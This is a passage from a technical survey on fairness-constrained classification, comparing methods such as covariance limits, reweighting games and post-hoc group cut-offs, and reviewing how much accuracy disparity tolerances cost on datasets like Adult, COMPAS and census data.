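The covariance is zero in every row, while the gap goes from 50 points in favour of A to 25 points in favour of B and then to zero. Equal selection rates do not guarantee a covariance near zero either, although Zafar and colleagues write that they bring it close to zero in a large sample. Two groups can have equal shares of scores above zero and very different average scores.

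Lohaus and colleagues showed the same thing with a trained model. They fitted a straight-line boundary to artificial data under the covariance limit, then shifted the line without rotating it. The shifted classifier satisfied the limit exactly as well as the original but had a different selection gap. They prove that such a shift never changes the covariance, because it adds the same constant to every score and the weights zᵢ − z̄ sum to zero. The limit therefore does not constrain the intercept, the parameter that most directly sets how many people the lender approves.

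Flexible models can even more easily meet the limit without narrowing the selection gap. In the first row of the table, A's average is zero only because one applicant has a very low score, and a flexible model can create such outliers wherever they do little harm to accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult census data, varying both c and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Changing c had no effect on the selection gap when regularisation was weak, but tightening c reduced the gap when regularisation was stronger. On Dutch census data, covariance limits worked reasonably well for linear models but failed for flexible ones, and on a set of celebrity photographs they achieved little with either.

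Their own method, SearchFair, uses a convex proxy only to guide a search. It trains a classifier on the loss plus λ times the proxy, measures the real selection gap of the result, and then changes λ. At λ = 0 the classifier favours one group, and at λ = 1 it usually favours the other. Under mild conditions the true gap changes continuously with λ, so some value in between gives a gap of zero, and ten rounds of halving the interval come close to it. The search needs only the measured gap and not its slope, so steps and jumps do not matter. In a comparison of six approaches on six datasets, including a constant classifier as a yardstick, SearchFair reliably found classifiers with gaps near zero. Among the trained approaches, only a 2019 method by Cotter and colleagues matched it. On the Adult dataset, however, the classifier SearchFair found was close to one that gives everybody the same answer.

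### A game between a learner and the multipliers

SearchFair handles two groups and one limit. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that also uses the measured gap to guide training, but it covers several groups and limits at once and works with any kind of model that accepts weighted training examples.

The algorithms require each group's selection rate to be within c of the overall rate. With two groups, a group's distance from the overall rate is the selection gap times the other group's share of the population. A tolerance of δ on the gap therefore corresponds to c = δ × (share of the larger group), or δ/2 when the groups are equal in size.

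Every limit k gets a multiplier λₖ, which acts as a price for exceeding it. The algorithm looks for a classifier that minimises, and multipliers that maximise,

error + Σ λₖ × (amount by which limit k is exceeded).

The paper describes this as a game. One player chooses the classifier and the other chooses the multipliers. If the classifier breaks a limit, the second player gains by raising that limit's price. If it meets every limit with room to spare, the second player does best by setting all prices to zero. When neither player can gain by changing course, the classifier is the most accurate one within the limits. The algorithm caps the total of the multipliers at a number B and then repeats these steps:

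1. Turn the current multipliers into a cost for each training example. Approving a member of a group with too high a selection rate carries an extra cost, and approving a member of a group with too low a rate carries a discount.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the reweighted examples.
3. Measure that classifier's actual selection rates, raise the multipliers of the limits it breaks and lower those of the limits it meets.
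4. Average all the classifiers and all the multipliers so far, and stop once neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by switching.

In the first round, the multipliers for "too high" and "too low" are equal and cancel out, so the first classifier is the unconstrained one. Suppose the groups are equal in size and, in a later round, the extra penalty for approving someone from A has reached s. Rejecting a repayer from A carries a penalty of 1, but approving that person now carries a penalty of s, so the example's training weight falls to 1 − s. The other weights are calculated the same way.

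| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 − s | 1 + s |
| Group B | 1 + s | 1 − s |

At s = 0.2, a lender who knows the true probabilities approves a member of A when 0.8η exceeds 1.2(1 − η), that is, when η is above 0.6. For B, the cut-off is 0.4. These are the exact-parity cut-offs from the previous section's worked example, so reweighting the data has the same effect as shifting the cut-offs. Unlike shifting the cut-offs, reweighting also works for a model that doesn't use group membership as an input.

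The algorithm outputs a mixture of all the classifiers it trained. For each new applicant, the lender draws one at random and applies it. The lender in the first section could reach a 15-point gap by drawing the classifiers with 20-point and 10-point gaps with equal probability. No fixed penalty reliably produced that gap.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture's error on new people is within 2ν of the lowest possible error under the limits, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. It exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus a term that shrinks as the groups' samples grow. For selection rates and two groups, the number of rounds is at most

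16 B² ln 5 / ν².

The guarantee depends heavily on the cap B. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the theorem allows a group's selection rate to overshoot its limit by about 10 points, which is more than most tolerances. Raising B to 100 reduces this to about one point but multiplies the worst-case number of rounds by 100. These bounds are for the least favourable data, so they are a poor guide to typical performance.

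The proof also assumes that step 2 finds the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes, which is infeasible for most kinds of model. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss instead. The algorithm therefore uses a proxy for accuracy, but it still adjusts the multipliers using the gap in actual decisions, which the covariance limit failed to control.

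A lender who does not want to randomize loan decisions can search over s directly. With two groups, the reweightings depend only on s, so the developer trains a classifier at each of many values and keeps the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity. On the training data, this grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities that the mixture reached, but the two performed almost identically on test data. The search quickly becomes impractical with more groups, since four groups require three dimensions for selection rates and six for equalized odds.

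### Steep curves and exact equality

Repeatedly training a large neural network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so developers often prefer to impose the limit within a single training run. Khatti and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score passes the cut-off. The curve's average over a group approximates the group's selection rate and has a slope that training can use. An outlier cannot distort this average much because each applicant contributes at most 1, however extreme the score.

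The approximation is good when few applicants fall on the sloping part of the curve. If every applicant's value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap in average values is at most ε, then the true selection gap is at most ε + 2γ, because each group's selection rate can differ from its average value by up to γ, and the two errors can be in opposite directions. The paper's bound is ε + γ, which is slightly too small. Suppose everyone in A has a value of 0.95 and everyone in B a value of 0.05, so that γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.90. The lender approves all of A and none of B, so the true gap is 1, while the paper's bound is 0.95.

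Khatti and colleagues impose the limit as a hard constraint. At each training step, their algorithm approximates the loss by a quadratic function and the limit by a linear one, solves the resulting small problem exactly, and uses the solution to update the parameters. They state the tolerance as a minimum ratio between selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule. They tested the algorithm on the Adult data and on records of law students taking the bar exam. With a standard S-curve, the trained models fell well short of the required ratio. With a curve 50 times steeper, the achieved ratio closely matched the required one. When they used a covariance limit instead, they found it hard to tell which value of c would produce a given ratio.

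These results are for training data, but the paper reports similar ones for test data. A very steep curve is nearly a step function, with no slope to follow except close to the cut-off, but Khatti and colleagues did not find training harder at the steepness they used. Training did take longer on Adult, where one run on a laptop took about 380 minutes with their preferred curve and 149 minutes with the covariance limit. On the smaller law-school data, every method took about 11 minutes.

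Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, drop the tolerance and require every group's selection rate to equal the overall rate. Their algorithm resembles the game above, except that the multipliers can take either sign. It trains the model for a while at the current multipliers, then adds to each multiplier a fixed fraction of that group's remaining difference, so the penalty grows until the difference disappears. In practice they take only one gradient step between multiplier updates, and they too replace decisions with an S-curve.

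Across ten random splits of the COMPAS data into training and test sets, requiring equality produced about the same disparity as a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 left visibly more. Barthakur and Chamon argue from this that tolerances should be avoided because they are difficult to choose. Their argument is reasonable when the aim is exact parity and the tolerance is only a technical convenience, but it doesn't apply when a regulator or a company has already chosen the tolerance.

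Exact equality also causes its own difficulties. If group A has 1,000 members in the data and B has 999, a deterministic classifier can give them the same selection rate only by approving everyone or no one, because no other fraction of 1,000 is also a fraction of 999. The S-curve hides this by allowing fractional approvals. Barthakur and Chamon's theory for exact equality needs stronger assumptions than the corresponding theory for ordinary limits. Their convergence theorem concerns an average over all rounds, so it does not guarantee that the final model meets the constraint, although the final models met it closely in their experiments.

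The developer can also set the selection rate. A target of 50% for every group gave the same test accuracy on COMPAS as requiring parity without fixing the rate. Targets of 10% and 90% produced nearly constant classifiers.

### Choosing the cut-offs after training

All this machinery is unnecessary if the developer has good probability estimates and may use group membership when deciding. The best classifier then applies the cut-offs from the previous section, and only the price t is unknown. Zeng and colleagues turned this into a procedure, which Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, set out as follows:

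1. For each group, fit a model that estimates the probability of a positive label, with no limit on disparity.
2. Estimate the group shares by counting.
3. Measure the selection gap at t = 0. If it is within the tolerance, keep the unconstrained classifier.
4. Otherwise, find the t closest to zero whose cut-offs bring the gap within the tolerance.

Step 4 searches for the right value of t by repeated halving. This works because raising t raises the cut-off in A and lowers it in B, so the gap in favour of A can only shrink. In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.05 requires t = 0.08. Starting from the range 0 to 0.1, the search tries 0.05 and finds a gap of 0.125, which is too large. It then tries 0.075 (a gap of 0.0625, still too large), 0.0875 (0.031, tighter than necessary) and 0.08125 (0.047), and closes in on 0.08. For 2,000 people, about 11 measurements are enough. Changing the tolerance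 requires repeating only this search.

When many applicants share the same estimated probability, the developer also needs the lottery from the previous section for people exactly at the cut-off. To reduce the gap from 20 points to 12, the lender with blocks of 50 applicants reverses its decisions for one whole block and then for 30 people chosen by lot from the next.

To limit the gap in selection rates, the search uses only the scores and the groups, not the labels. If the probability estimates are poor, accuracy falls, but the gap on the sample still ends up within the tolerance. A limit on the true positive gap gives less protection, because measuring that gap requires accurate labels, and enough of them, in every group.

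The main drawback is that the finished model may be poorly suited to the new cut-offs. A model of limited flexibility can separate applicants well around a probability of 0.5 but badly around 0.4 or 0.6, and no choice of t can fix that. Agarwal and colleagues note that adjusting a finished classifier is not guaranteed to give the most accurate result within the limit. Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2017 that, under equalized odds, this adjustment can fall short of the optimum.

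### Moving along the curve without retraining

Methods that impose the tolerance during training produce a model for one tolerance, so the developer has to train again if a regulator later demands a smaller gap. Sakata and Fukuchi aim to prepare the model for whatever cut-offs may be needed, so that the developer can still choose them after training.

They start from a formula for how much accuracy a looser tolerance restores. Take the classifier at exact parity and relax the tolerance to δ. Some people's decisions change, namely those whose probability lies between the parity cut-off and the new one. Then

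accuracy at δ = accuracy at parity + average of |2η − 1| over everyone, counting only the people whose decisions change.

In the worked example, relaxing the tolerance from 0 to 0.125 changes the decision for 6.25% of each group. In group A, the people affected have probabilities from 0.55 to 0.60, so |2η − 1| averages 0.15 and the formula gives a recovery of 0.94 points, as in the previous section's table. Accuracy recovers fastest when many people are close to the parity cut-off, because their decisions change first and they have the largest |2η − 1| in the affected range.

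Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train a model that moves people towards that cut-off. The model transforms an applicant's details into new features, then predicts the label from them. The predictor is trained only to predict accurately. The transformation is trained both to make predictions accurate and to bring everyone between the parity cut-off and the ordinary cut-off close to the parity cut-off, and the developer sets a weight to balance these two goals. The parity cut-off shifts as the model changes, so the algorithm recomputes it for every batch of training data, using smooth curves instead of yes-or-no decisions so that the calculation has a slope. After training, the developer picks a tolerance and runs the same search for t as before.

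The formula accounts for only part of the effect. Concentrating people near the parity cut-off improves the second term, but it could lower the first, accuracy at parity, which the prediction goal is meant to protect. No transformation of the inputs can beat the optimal cut-offs applied to the true probabilities, so any gain from the method comes from compensating for imperfect estimates.

The experiments use four datasets (Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face photographs), with five runs on each. Sakata and Fukuchi score each method by the area its accuracy–disparity curve covers relative to a poor reference point, so a larger area is better. Their method covered more area than the plain search for t on all four datasets. The difference was clear on the celebrity photographs (0.82 against 0.73), but on Adult (0.80 against 0.79) it was well within the variation between runs. A method that retrains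 the model for every tolerance did better on two of the four datasets, but it also produced some much worse classifiers.

An alternative approach feeds the desired trade-off into the network as an extra input, so that one model can approximate many. According to earlier work that Sakata and Fukuchi cite, such a network has to be roughly twice as wide to match separately trained ones. Their own method needs little computation per decision, but it handles only two groups and yes-or-no labels, does not yet cover equalized odds, and requires data on each applicant's group.

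### Several tolerances at once

A single parameter t is enough to enforce one limit on two groups. With limits on several measures, the developer has to find cut-offs that satisfy all of them, and such cut-offs may not exist. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, solve this by searching over error rates instead of cut-offs.

Each cut-off on the model's score gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and plotting these pairs produces the group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between two cut-offs gives any point on the straight line joining their pairs, and mixing in random decisions gives points further inside the curve. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex region for each group. Accuracy is a linear function of the rates, and so are the selection, true positive and false positive gaps. Finding the most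 accurate combination within the tolerance is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even with many groups.

Jiang and Dobriban also allow limits on precision, the share of positive decisions that turn out to be right, such as the share of a lender's approved applicants who repay. Precision is a ratio, so it does not fit directly into a linear programme. They therefore fix a central value q and require each group's precision to be within δ/2 of it. Multiplying by the number of approvals makes this requirement linear. The algorithm solves the programme for a grid of values of q and keeps the best solution.

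Limits on the gaps between groups in selection, true positive and false positive rates can always be met together, because approving everyone satisfies all three. Adding a limit on the gap in precision can make the limits incompatible. Suppose a lender has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and the base rates of repayment are 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Then 86% of approved applicants repay in A and 73% in B, a precision gap of 13 points.

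When the programme has no solution, the algorithm multiplies every tolerance by the same factor and searches for the smallest factor that makes the limits compatible. A developer who asked for 5 points on four measures might learn that 5.2 points is the tightest limit all four can meet. The experiments rarely required this adjustment, and the factor was about 1.04 when they did. The factor is specific to the model and the sample, and does not show which limits conflict. Jiang and Dobriban let the user decide whether to relax one limit more than another.

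After finding the target rates, the algorithm has to produce decisions that match them. If a group's target lies inside its ROC curve, the algorithm makes the classifier worse for that group by replacing some decisions with random ones, changing as few as possible. Anyone in the group can receive a random decision, including applicants whose cases are clear. Jiang and Dobriban leave restricting the randomness to part of the population for future work.

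With tolerances of 5 points on selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision, accuracy on COMPAS fell from 68% to 61%. A benchmark optimised on the test data itself reached 62%. On US census income data with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, which the benchmark also reached. The average precision gap on test data was 7 points for both datasets, but the paper counts the 5-point limit as met because 5 points is within two standard deviations of that average.

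Enforcing several limits at once can also leave a classifier with little value. On the census data, tolerances of 10 points on true positive rates, precision and the share of rejected people who were truly positive lowered accuracy from 78% to 57%, and the selection gap, which no limit covered, doubled from 24 points to 48. Khatti and colleagues got a similar result on Adult. Accuracy was 81.4% with a minimum ratio of 0.8 in selection rates and 84.6% with a limit on a second measure, which they call equal impact. With both limits it was 75.7%, against 75.6% for predicting a low income for everyone.

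### When the decision may not depend on group

Cut-offs that differ by group require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat applicants differently because of it. Law or policy may forbid this even where it allows the use of group labels in training. The covariance limit and the reweighting game both suit this situation, because they can train a model that does not use the group as an input.

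A model that must narrow the gap without seeing group membership has to rely on other inputs that correlate with it, so its treatment of people still depends on group. Lipton and colleagues made this objection in 2018, in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* If the other inputs fully reveal the group, the trained model can reproduce group-specific cut-offs, and the ban only hides them. If they reveal it partly, the model rewards or penalises people for traits that have no bearing on the outcome. In their artificial hiring data, only work experience mattered, and men had more of it on average. A group-blind classifier trained for parity came close to it by favouring long hair. As a result, some short-haired women lost offers they would have received without the limit, and some long-haired men gained offers. Lipton and colleagues concluded that using group-specific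 cut-offs openly is more accurate and more transparent about what the lender or employer is doing.

Suppose the lender in the previous section's worked example may not use the group but sees a type of postcode that matches it for 80% of the people in each group and carries no other information about repayment. To reach exact parity with the least loss of accuracy, the lender needs a cut-off of about 0.67 for A-type postcodes and 0.33 for B-type ones. A lender who sees the group needs only 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The postcode cut-offs have to move further because each also applies to some members of the other group. Accuracy drops by 3.5 points instead of 1.25. About 4% of group B, those with A-type postcodes and a repayment chance between 0.5 and 0.67, lose loans that the unconstrained lender would have given them. With group-specific cut-offs, nobody in B loses a loan. If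 the postcode matched the group for 90% of people, accuracy would drop by about 2 points.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study the same effect for classifiers learned from limited data. They show that a group-blind rule that limits the true positive gap relies on an implicit guess at each person's group. The rule adjusts the decision one way if the person's details suggest group A and the other way if they suggest group B, and the adjustment is small when the details leave the group in doubt. Errors in this guess add to the unavoidable loss of accuracy. When the tolerance is very strict, they find that the added error may approach a constant that rules out useful prediction.

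Hou and Zhang's procedure adjusts any finished model, whether or not the developer knows each person's group. It therefore avoids the need to know an applicant's group, which Agarwal and colleagues listed as a disadvantage of adjusting a model after training. When the group is unknown, the developer also estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, given their other details, and uses this estimate in place of the group.

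The choice between the two kinds of rule therefore depends on what a ban on using group membership is meant to achieve. A group-blind classifier satisfies a ban meant to ensure that two people with identical files get the same decision. But training it under a disparity limit makes it rely on stand-ins for group, so it doesn't satisfy a ban meant to keep group from influencing the decision. All of these methods need group labels for the people in the training data, and Agarwal and colleagues left the case without such labels as an open problem.

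## How much accuracy does a tighter tolerance cost on real data?

On real data, the accuracy lost to a tolerance ranges from none to most of what the model adds. The loss depends mainly on how large the gap is before it is limited, which measure the limit applies to and how many groups it covers. The loss at a particular tolerance is harder to find, because the largest and most recent studies plot their curves and summarise each one in a single score.

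### The newest curves

Sakata and Fukuchi, whose training method the previous section described, measured curves for the selection gap on four datasets. The CelebA photographs are labeled by whether the face is attractive, and the UTKFace photographs by whether the person is 30 or older. The groups are men and women in both of these datasets and in the Adult income data. The COMPAS data record whether a defendant reoffended within two years, and the groups are white defendants and everyone else.

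They tested their own method and the plain search for cut-offs at ten tolerances, spaced evenly from zero to the unconstrained gap. They also tested three other methods, FairBiNN, EPO and YOTO, at ten settings each. FairBiNN and EPO train a new network for every setting, while YOTO trains one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input. The table gives each method's average on the area score from the previous section, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

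| Dataset | Sakata and Fukuchi's method | Cut-off search alone | FairBiNN | EPO | YOTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.15 |
| UTKFace | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| Adult | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.13 |

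These scores rank methods but do not show how much accuracy a classifier loses under a tighter tolerance. Before measuring the area, Sakata and Fukuchi rescale accuracy and disparity so that the lowest and highest values reached by any method become 0 and 1. A score of 0.82 therefore cannot be converted into points of accuracy, and the same curve would score differently if it were compared with other methods.

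The averages also don't show how much the ranking changes between runs. On COMPAS, Sakata and Fukuchi's method beats the plain search by 0.057 on average, but the median lead is 0.002, so a typical run shows almost no difference. On Adult, their method was ahead in most runs, but one poor run pulled the average lead down to 0.016, below the lower quartile of 0.020.

### The best possible curve

A measured curve shows what particular methods achieved, which may be well short of what is possible. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the best possible curve without training any classifier under a disparity limit. The estimate requires only each person's group and soft label, the probability that their true label is positive. But most datasets contain only hard labels, which record the outcome as yes or no.

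Soft labels are enough because the best curve depends only on how these probabilities are distributed within each group, as the second section showed. Soft labels also give the expected number of mistakes directly. Rejecting someone with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.7 expected mistakes, and approving them adds 0.3.

Suppose four applicants in group A have soft labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, and four in group B have 0.8, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.1.

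| Cut-offs (A, B) | Approvals (A, B) | Selection gap | Expected mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3 of 4, 1 of 4 | 50 points | 2.25 of 8 | 71.9% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 2 of 4, 2 of 4 | 0 | 2.45 of 8 | 69.4% |

This gives two points on the curve without needing to know who repaid. We can estimate true positive rates the same way, by weighting each approval by its soft label. With the ordinary cut-off, group A's approved applicants account for 2.15 of its 2.45 expected repayers, a true positive rate of 88%.

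The full procedure splits the soft labels into two parts. It uses the first part to estimate each group's share of the population and, for equal opportunity, the share of people who are in each group and have a positive label. It uses these estimates to convert a given penalty on disparity into a cut-off for each group. It then uses the second part to calculate the error and the gap at those cut-offs. Repeating this with different penalties traces the curve. For the selection gap, the penalty never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, because at that penalty the classifier would already reject everyone in A and approve everyone in B.

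The paper tested the estimate on artificial data with known probabilities, the CIFAR-10H image set and the Adult dataset. Each CIFAR-10H image's soft label is the average of the labels that different people gave that image. Over five runs on each dataset, the estimated curve had a lower error than nearly all the competing methods, including the reweighting game of Agarwal and colleagues, and it varied least between runs. The exception was MIFPO, which often gave an even lower curve for the selection gap. MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, so its curve may not be attainable.

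Many of the competing methods also had errors above the lowest possible level when the disparity limit had no effect. Part of their distance from the best curve therefore comes from underlying predictions that were worse than they could have been, not from limiting disparity.

The Adult estimate is less reliable than the other two because its soft labels come from a logistic regression trained on the recorded outcomes, so the error is calculated from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives people a 90% chance when the true figure is 70%, the estimate counts a 10% error among them instead of 30%, and the "best possible" curve is better than any classifier can achieve. Lenders and courts have the same problem because they see only one outcome per person. A lender can't repeat a loan 50 times to find the probability that the borrower will repay.

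The theoretical guarantee also needs a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the estimated error at a given price is within one percentage point of the truth, the bound requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part alone, whereas Adult has about 49,000 records in total. The bound covers the worst case, so the estimate may be much better in practice, but the guarantee doesn't establish this.

### Eleven thousand models

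The most thorough comparison on real data is Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They asked whether any method does better than taking an accurate model and choosing a cut-off for each group. They measured disparity by the equalized odds gap.

The experiments tested 20 algorithms. Four were unconstrained models (gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), and the rest combined one of these with one of five methods for reducing disparity. Training each algorithm 50 times with randomly chosen settings produced 1,000 models per scenario, or 11,000 across 11 scenarios. Ten scenarios used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey, once with four racial groups and once with only the white and black groups. The other used a survey of medical spending.

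Such models are hard to compare because they differ in both accuracy and disparity. Suppose one model is 80% accurate with a 20-point disparity, and another, trained under a limit, is 78% accurate with a 5-point disparity. The second may come from a better method of reducing disparity, or it may just be at a different point on the same trade-off curve.

Cruz and Hardt deal with this by "unprocessing" every model, which means keeping its scores but choosing new cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy, regardless of disparity. If the second model's accuracy then rises only to 79%, its scores are less informative than the first model's. The fair way to compare the two at the same tolerance is to give the first model new cut-offs that bring its gap down to 5 points, and see whether it is still more than 78% accurate.

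In each scenario, they chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its disparity. They then searched for the best cut-offs at tolerances from zero up to the model's own disparity, in steps of one percentage point, and tested them on held-out data. In all 11 scenarios, this single model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every tolerance, within 95% confidence intervals.

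The differences between methods shrank accordingly. On the income task, the constrained and unconstrained models barely overlapped when plotted by accuracy and disparity, but after unprocessing they formed overlapping clusters. Most of the apparent difference between methods came from how strictly each had limited disparity.

Training under a limit sometimes produced better scores. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the best model after unprocessing came from a method designed to reduce disparity. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since the reweighting game took at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary boosted-tree model. A developer who wants to lose little accuracy is therefore better off concentrating on making the model predict well and choosing the cut-offs afterwards.

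The study also shows how often a tolerance does not reduce accuracy. The table gives the most accurate model's equalized odds gap between white and black people.

| What the model predicts | Records in the full dataset | Gap without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | 16 points |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | under 10 points |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | under 10 points |
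| Change of address | 0.6 million | under 1 point |
| Employment | 2.3 million | under 1 point |

A 10-point tolerance requires no change on four of these tasks, and a 1-point tolerance requires none on two. Cruz and Hardt conclude that those two tasks are poor tests of fairness methods when there are only two groups. For a company or regulator, this means that a strict-sounding promise may not reduce accuracy at all, and that nobody can tell whether it will without measuring the starting gap.

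The effect of a tolerance also depends on the number of groups. With four racial groups instead of two, the income model's gap rises from 16 points to 38, because the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups. A 20-point tolerance therefore has no effect with two groups but requires a large change with four.

Cruz and Hardt's conclusion is strongest for large tables of data where the decision may depend on group. They did not test images, and Sakata and Fukuchi's largest gain over the plain search was on photographs. The two studies are compatible, because choosing cut-offs after training works well when the model's probabilities are close to the truth, which is easier to achieve with a million census records than with faces. Sakata and Fukuchi also trained their models with a loss that gives less weight to easy cases. Such a loss is not designed to produce accurate probabilities,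 which may have put the plain search at a disadvantage. On the medical survey, which has about 49,000 records, Cruz and Hardt's confidence intervals were wide, so they could have missed small advantages for other methods.

### Why bail looked expensive and public services cheap

Two well-known earlier studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data from Broward County to estimate what would be lost if black and white defendants had to be detained before trial at equal rates. They assumed that the county detains 30% of defendants, whichever rule it uses. Without that requirement, a rule that detains the defendants with the highest estimated risk of violent crime would detain about 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones.

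| What must be equal across races | Extra violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Detention rates among those who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Detention rates among those with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means that the unconstrained rule would have released the defendant. These are the costs of exact equality, but since the curve is convex, halving the gap in detention rates would add at most 4.5% to violent crime.

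In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had too few places for everyone who might need them. A model ranked people or cases by need, and the programme served those at the top of the list. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group while keeping the number of places fixed, which greatly reduced disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy.

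Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure performance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report the relative change in a rare and serious outcome. Suppose a county releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 10% of those released commit a violent crime. A 9% increase would add about six crimes to those 70. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each extra crime also means that the county detains one more person who would not have committed one. The rule therefore makes about 13 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants, so a 9% rise in violent crime corresponds to a drop in accuracy of only 1.3 percentage points.

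Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision, the share of the people served who turned out to need the service. Suppose a programme with 1,000 places moves 50 of them from people with an average 60% chance of needing help to people with an average 56% chance. It then reaches two fewer people in need, and its precision falls by 0.2 points. Fixed capacity keeps the loss small when many people just above and just below the cut-off have similar scores. Broward's capacity was also fixed, so fixed capacity alone does not keep the loss small. The loss depends on how many places change hands and how different the people who gain them are from those who lose them.

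The studies also equalised different things. Rodolfa and colleagues compared the share of people in need whom the programme reached in each group, which is the equal opportunity measure. This lets a group with more need receive more places. Requiring equal detention rates does not allow for differences in risk, and it reduced performance the most of the three requirements in Broward County.

Neither finding can therefore be applied to a new case without checking these details. It is reasonable to expect fairness to reduce accuracy very little in a service that ranks people by need and equalises true positive rates, but that expectation is unreliable when the limit is on differences in detention rates, risk differs between groups and each missed case does serious harm.

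### What makes published curves unreliable

Much of the evidence comes from a few old datasets. One of them, Adult, is based on the 1994 census. In 2021, Ding and colleagues argued in *Retiring Adult* that researchers should replace it, partly because of its $50,000 income threshold. That income was at about the 76th percentile for everyone in the data but the 89th for women. A different threshold would have changed the gap between men's and women's base rates, and so how much accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying demographic parity, even with the same people.

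Accuracy losses on Adult also look smaller than they are. Predicting a low income for everyone is right 75.6% of the time, so a model with 84.6% accuracy improves on that by only nine points. Losing three points removes a third of that improvement.

Cruz and Hardt left out two other popular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. Earlier work had found that COMPAS has biased measurements and inputs that leak information about the label. German Credit has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and has coding errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex. Researchers still use Adult and COMPAS, and Sakata and Fukuchi included both among their four datasets in 2026.

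Weak baselines distort comparisons even on good data. If a new method starts from a better model than its rival, its curve will look better whether or not it handles disparity well. Cruz and Hardt note that researchers found similar problems in web search, recommendation systems and image generation, where well-tuned simple methods matched newer ones that were supposed to be better. Cruz and Hardt also found that some constrained models had higher test accuracy than unconstrained boosted trees, so a comparison with those trees alone would have made the disparity limit appear to improve accuracy.

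The noise from a single random split into training and test data is larger than many of the differences that papers report. In the second section's worked example, exact parity changes one decision in eight and lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. If the lender tests both rules on the same 300 people, a typical test set for German Credit, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about two points. In roughly one split in four, parity would seem to *raise* accuracy. With 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 points and the loss in accuracy becomes clear. Small datasets therefore need many splits, although even these reuse the same few people.

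The hardest problem to fix with more data is that accuracy may not be what the decision-maker cares about. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the value of a detention rule as

u = (share of defendants who are detained and would otherwise commit a violent crime) − c × (share detained),

where c is the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. A short calculation links this to accuracy:

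accuracy = 1 − (share who would commit a violent crime) + 2u, with c = 1/2.

Judging a rule by its accuracy thus means assuming that preventing one violent crime is worth detaining two people. A county that gives detention more or less weight than that has a different curve. Even u counts all violent crimes as equally bad and ignores long-term effects.

The difference can be large. Suppose the lender in the worked example loses five times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. It should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above five-sixths. The table compares the lender's most profitable rule with the most profitable rule that has equal selection rates. One unit of profit is what one good loan earns.

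| Rule | Cut-offs (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Accuracy | Profit per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.83, 0.83 | 20.8%, 0% | 58.7% | 52 |
| Exact parity | 0.93, 0.73 | 8.3%, 8.3% | 56.1% | 17 |

Accuracy falls by 2.6 points, but profit falls by two-thirds. The lender gives up profitable loans in A and makes loans in B that lose money on average. An accuracy curve alone would badly understate what the limit costs this lender, and in other settings it could overstate the loss. This is a good reason to plot disparity against how well the decision-maker achieves its actual goal, as Wilms and Heitz do.

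## When does a tighter tolerance cost no accuracy?

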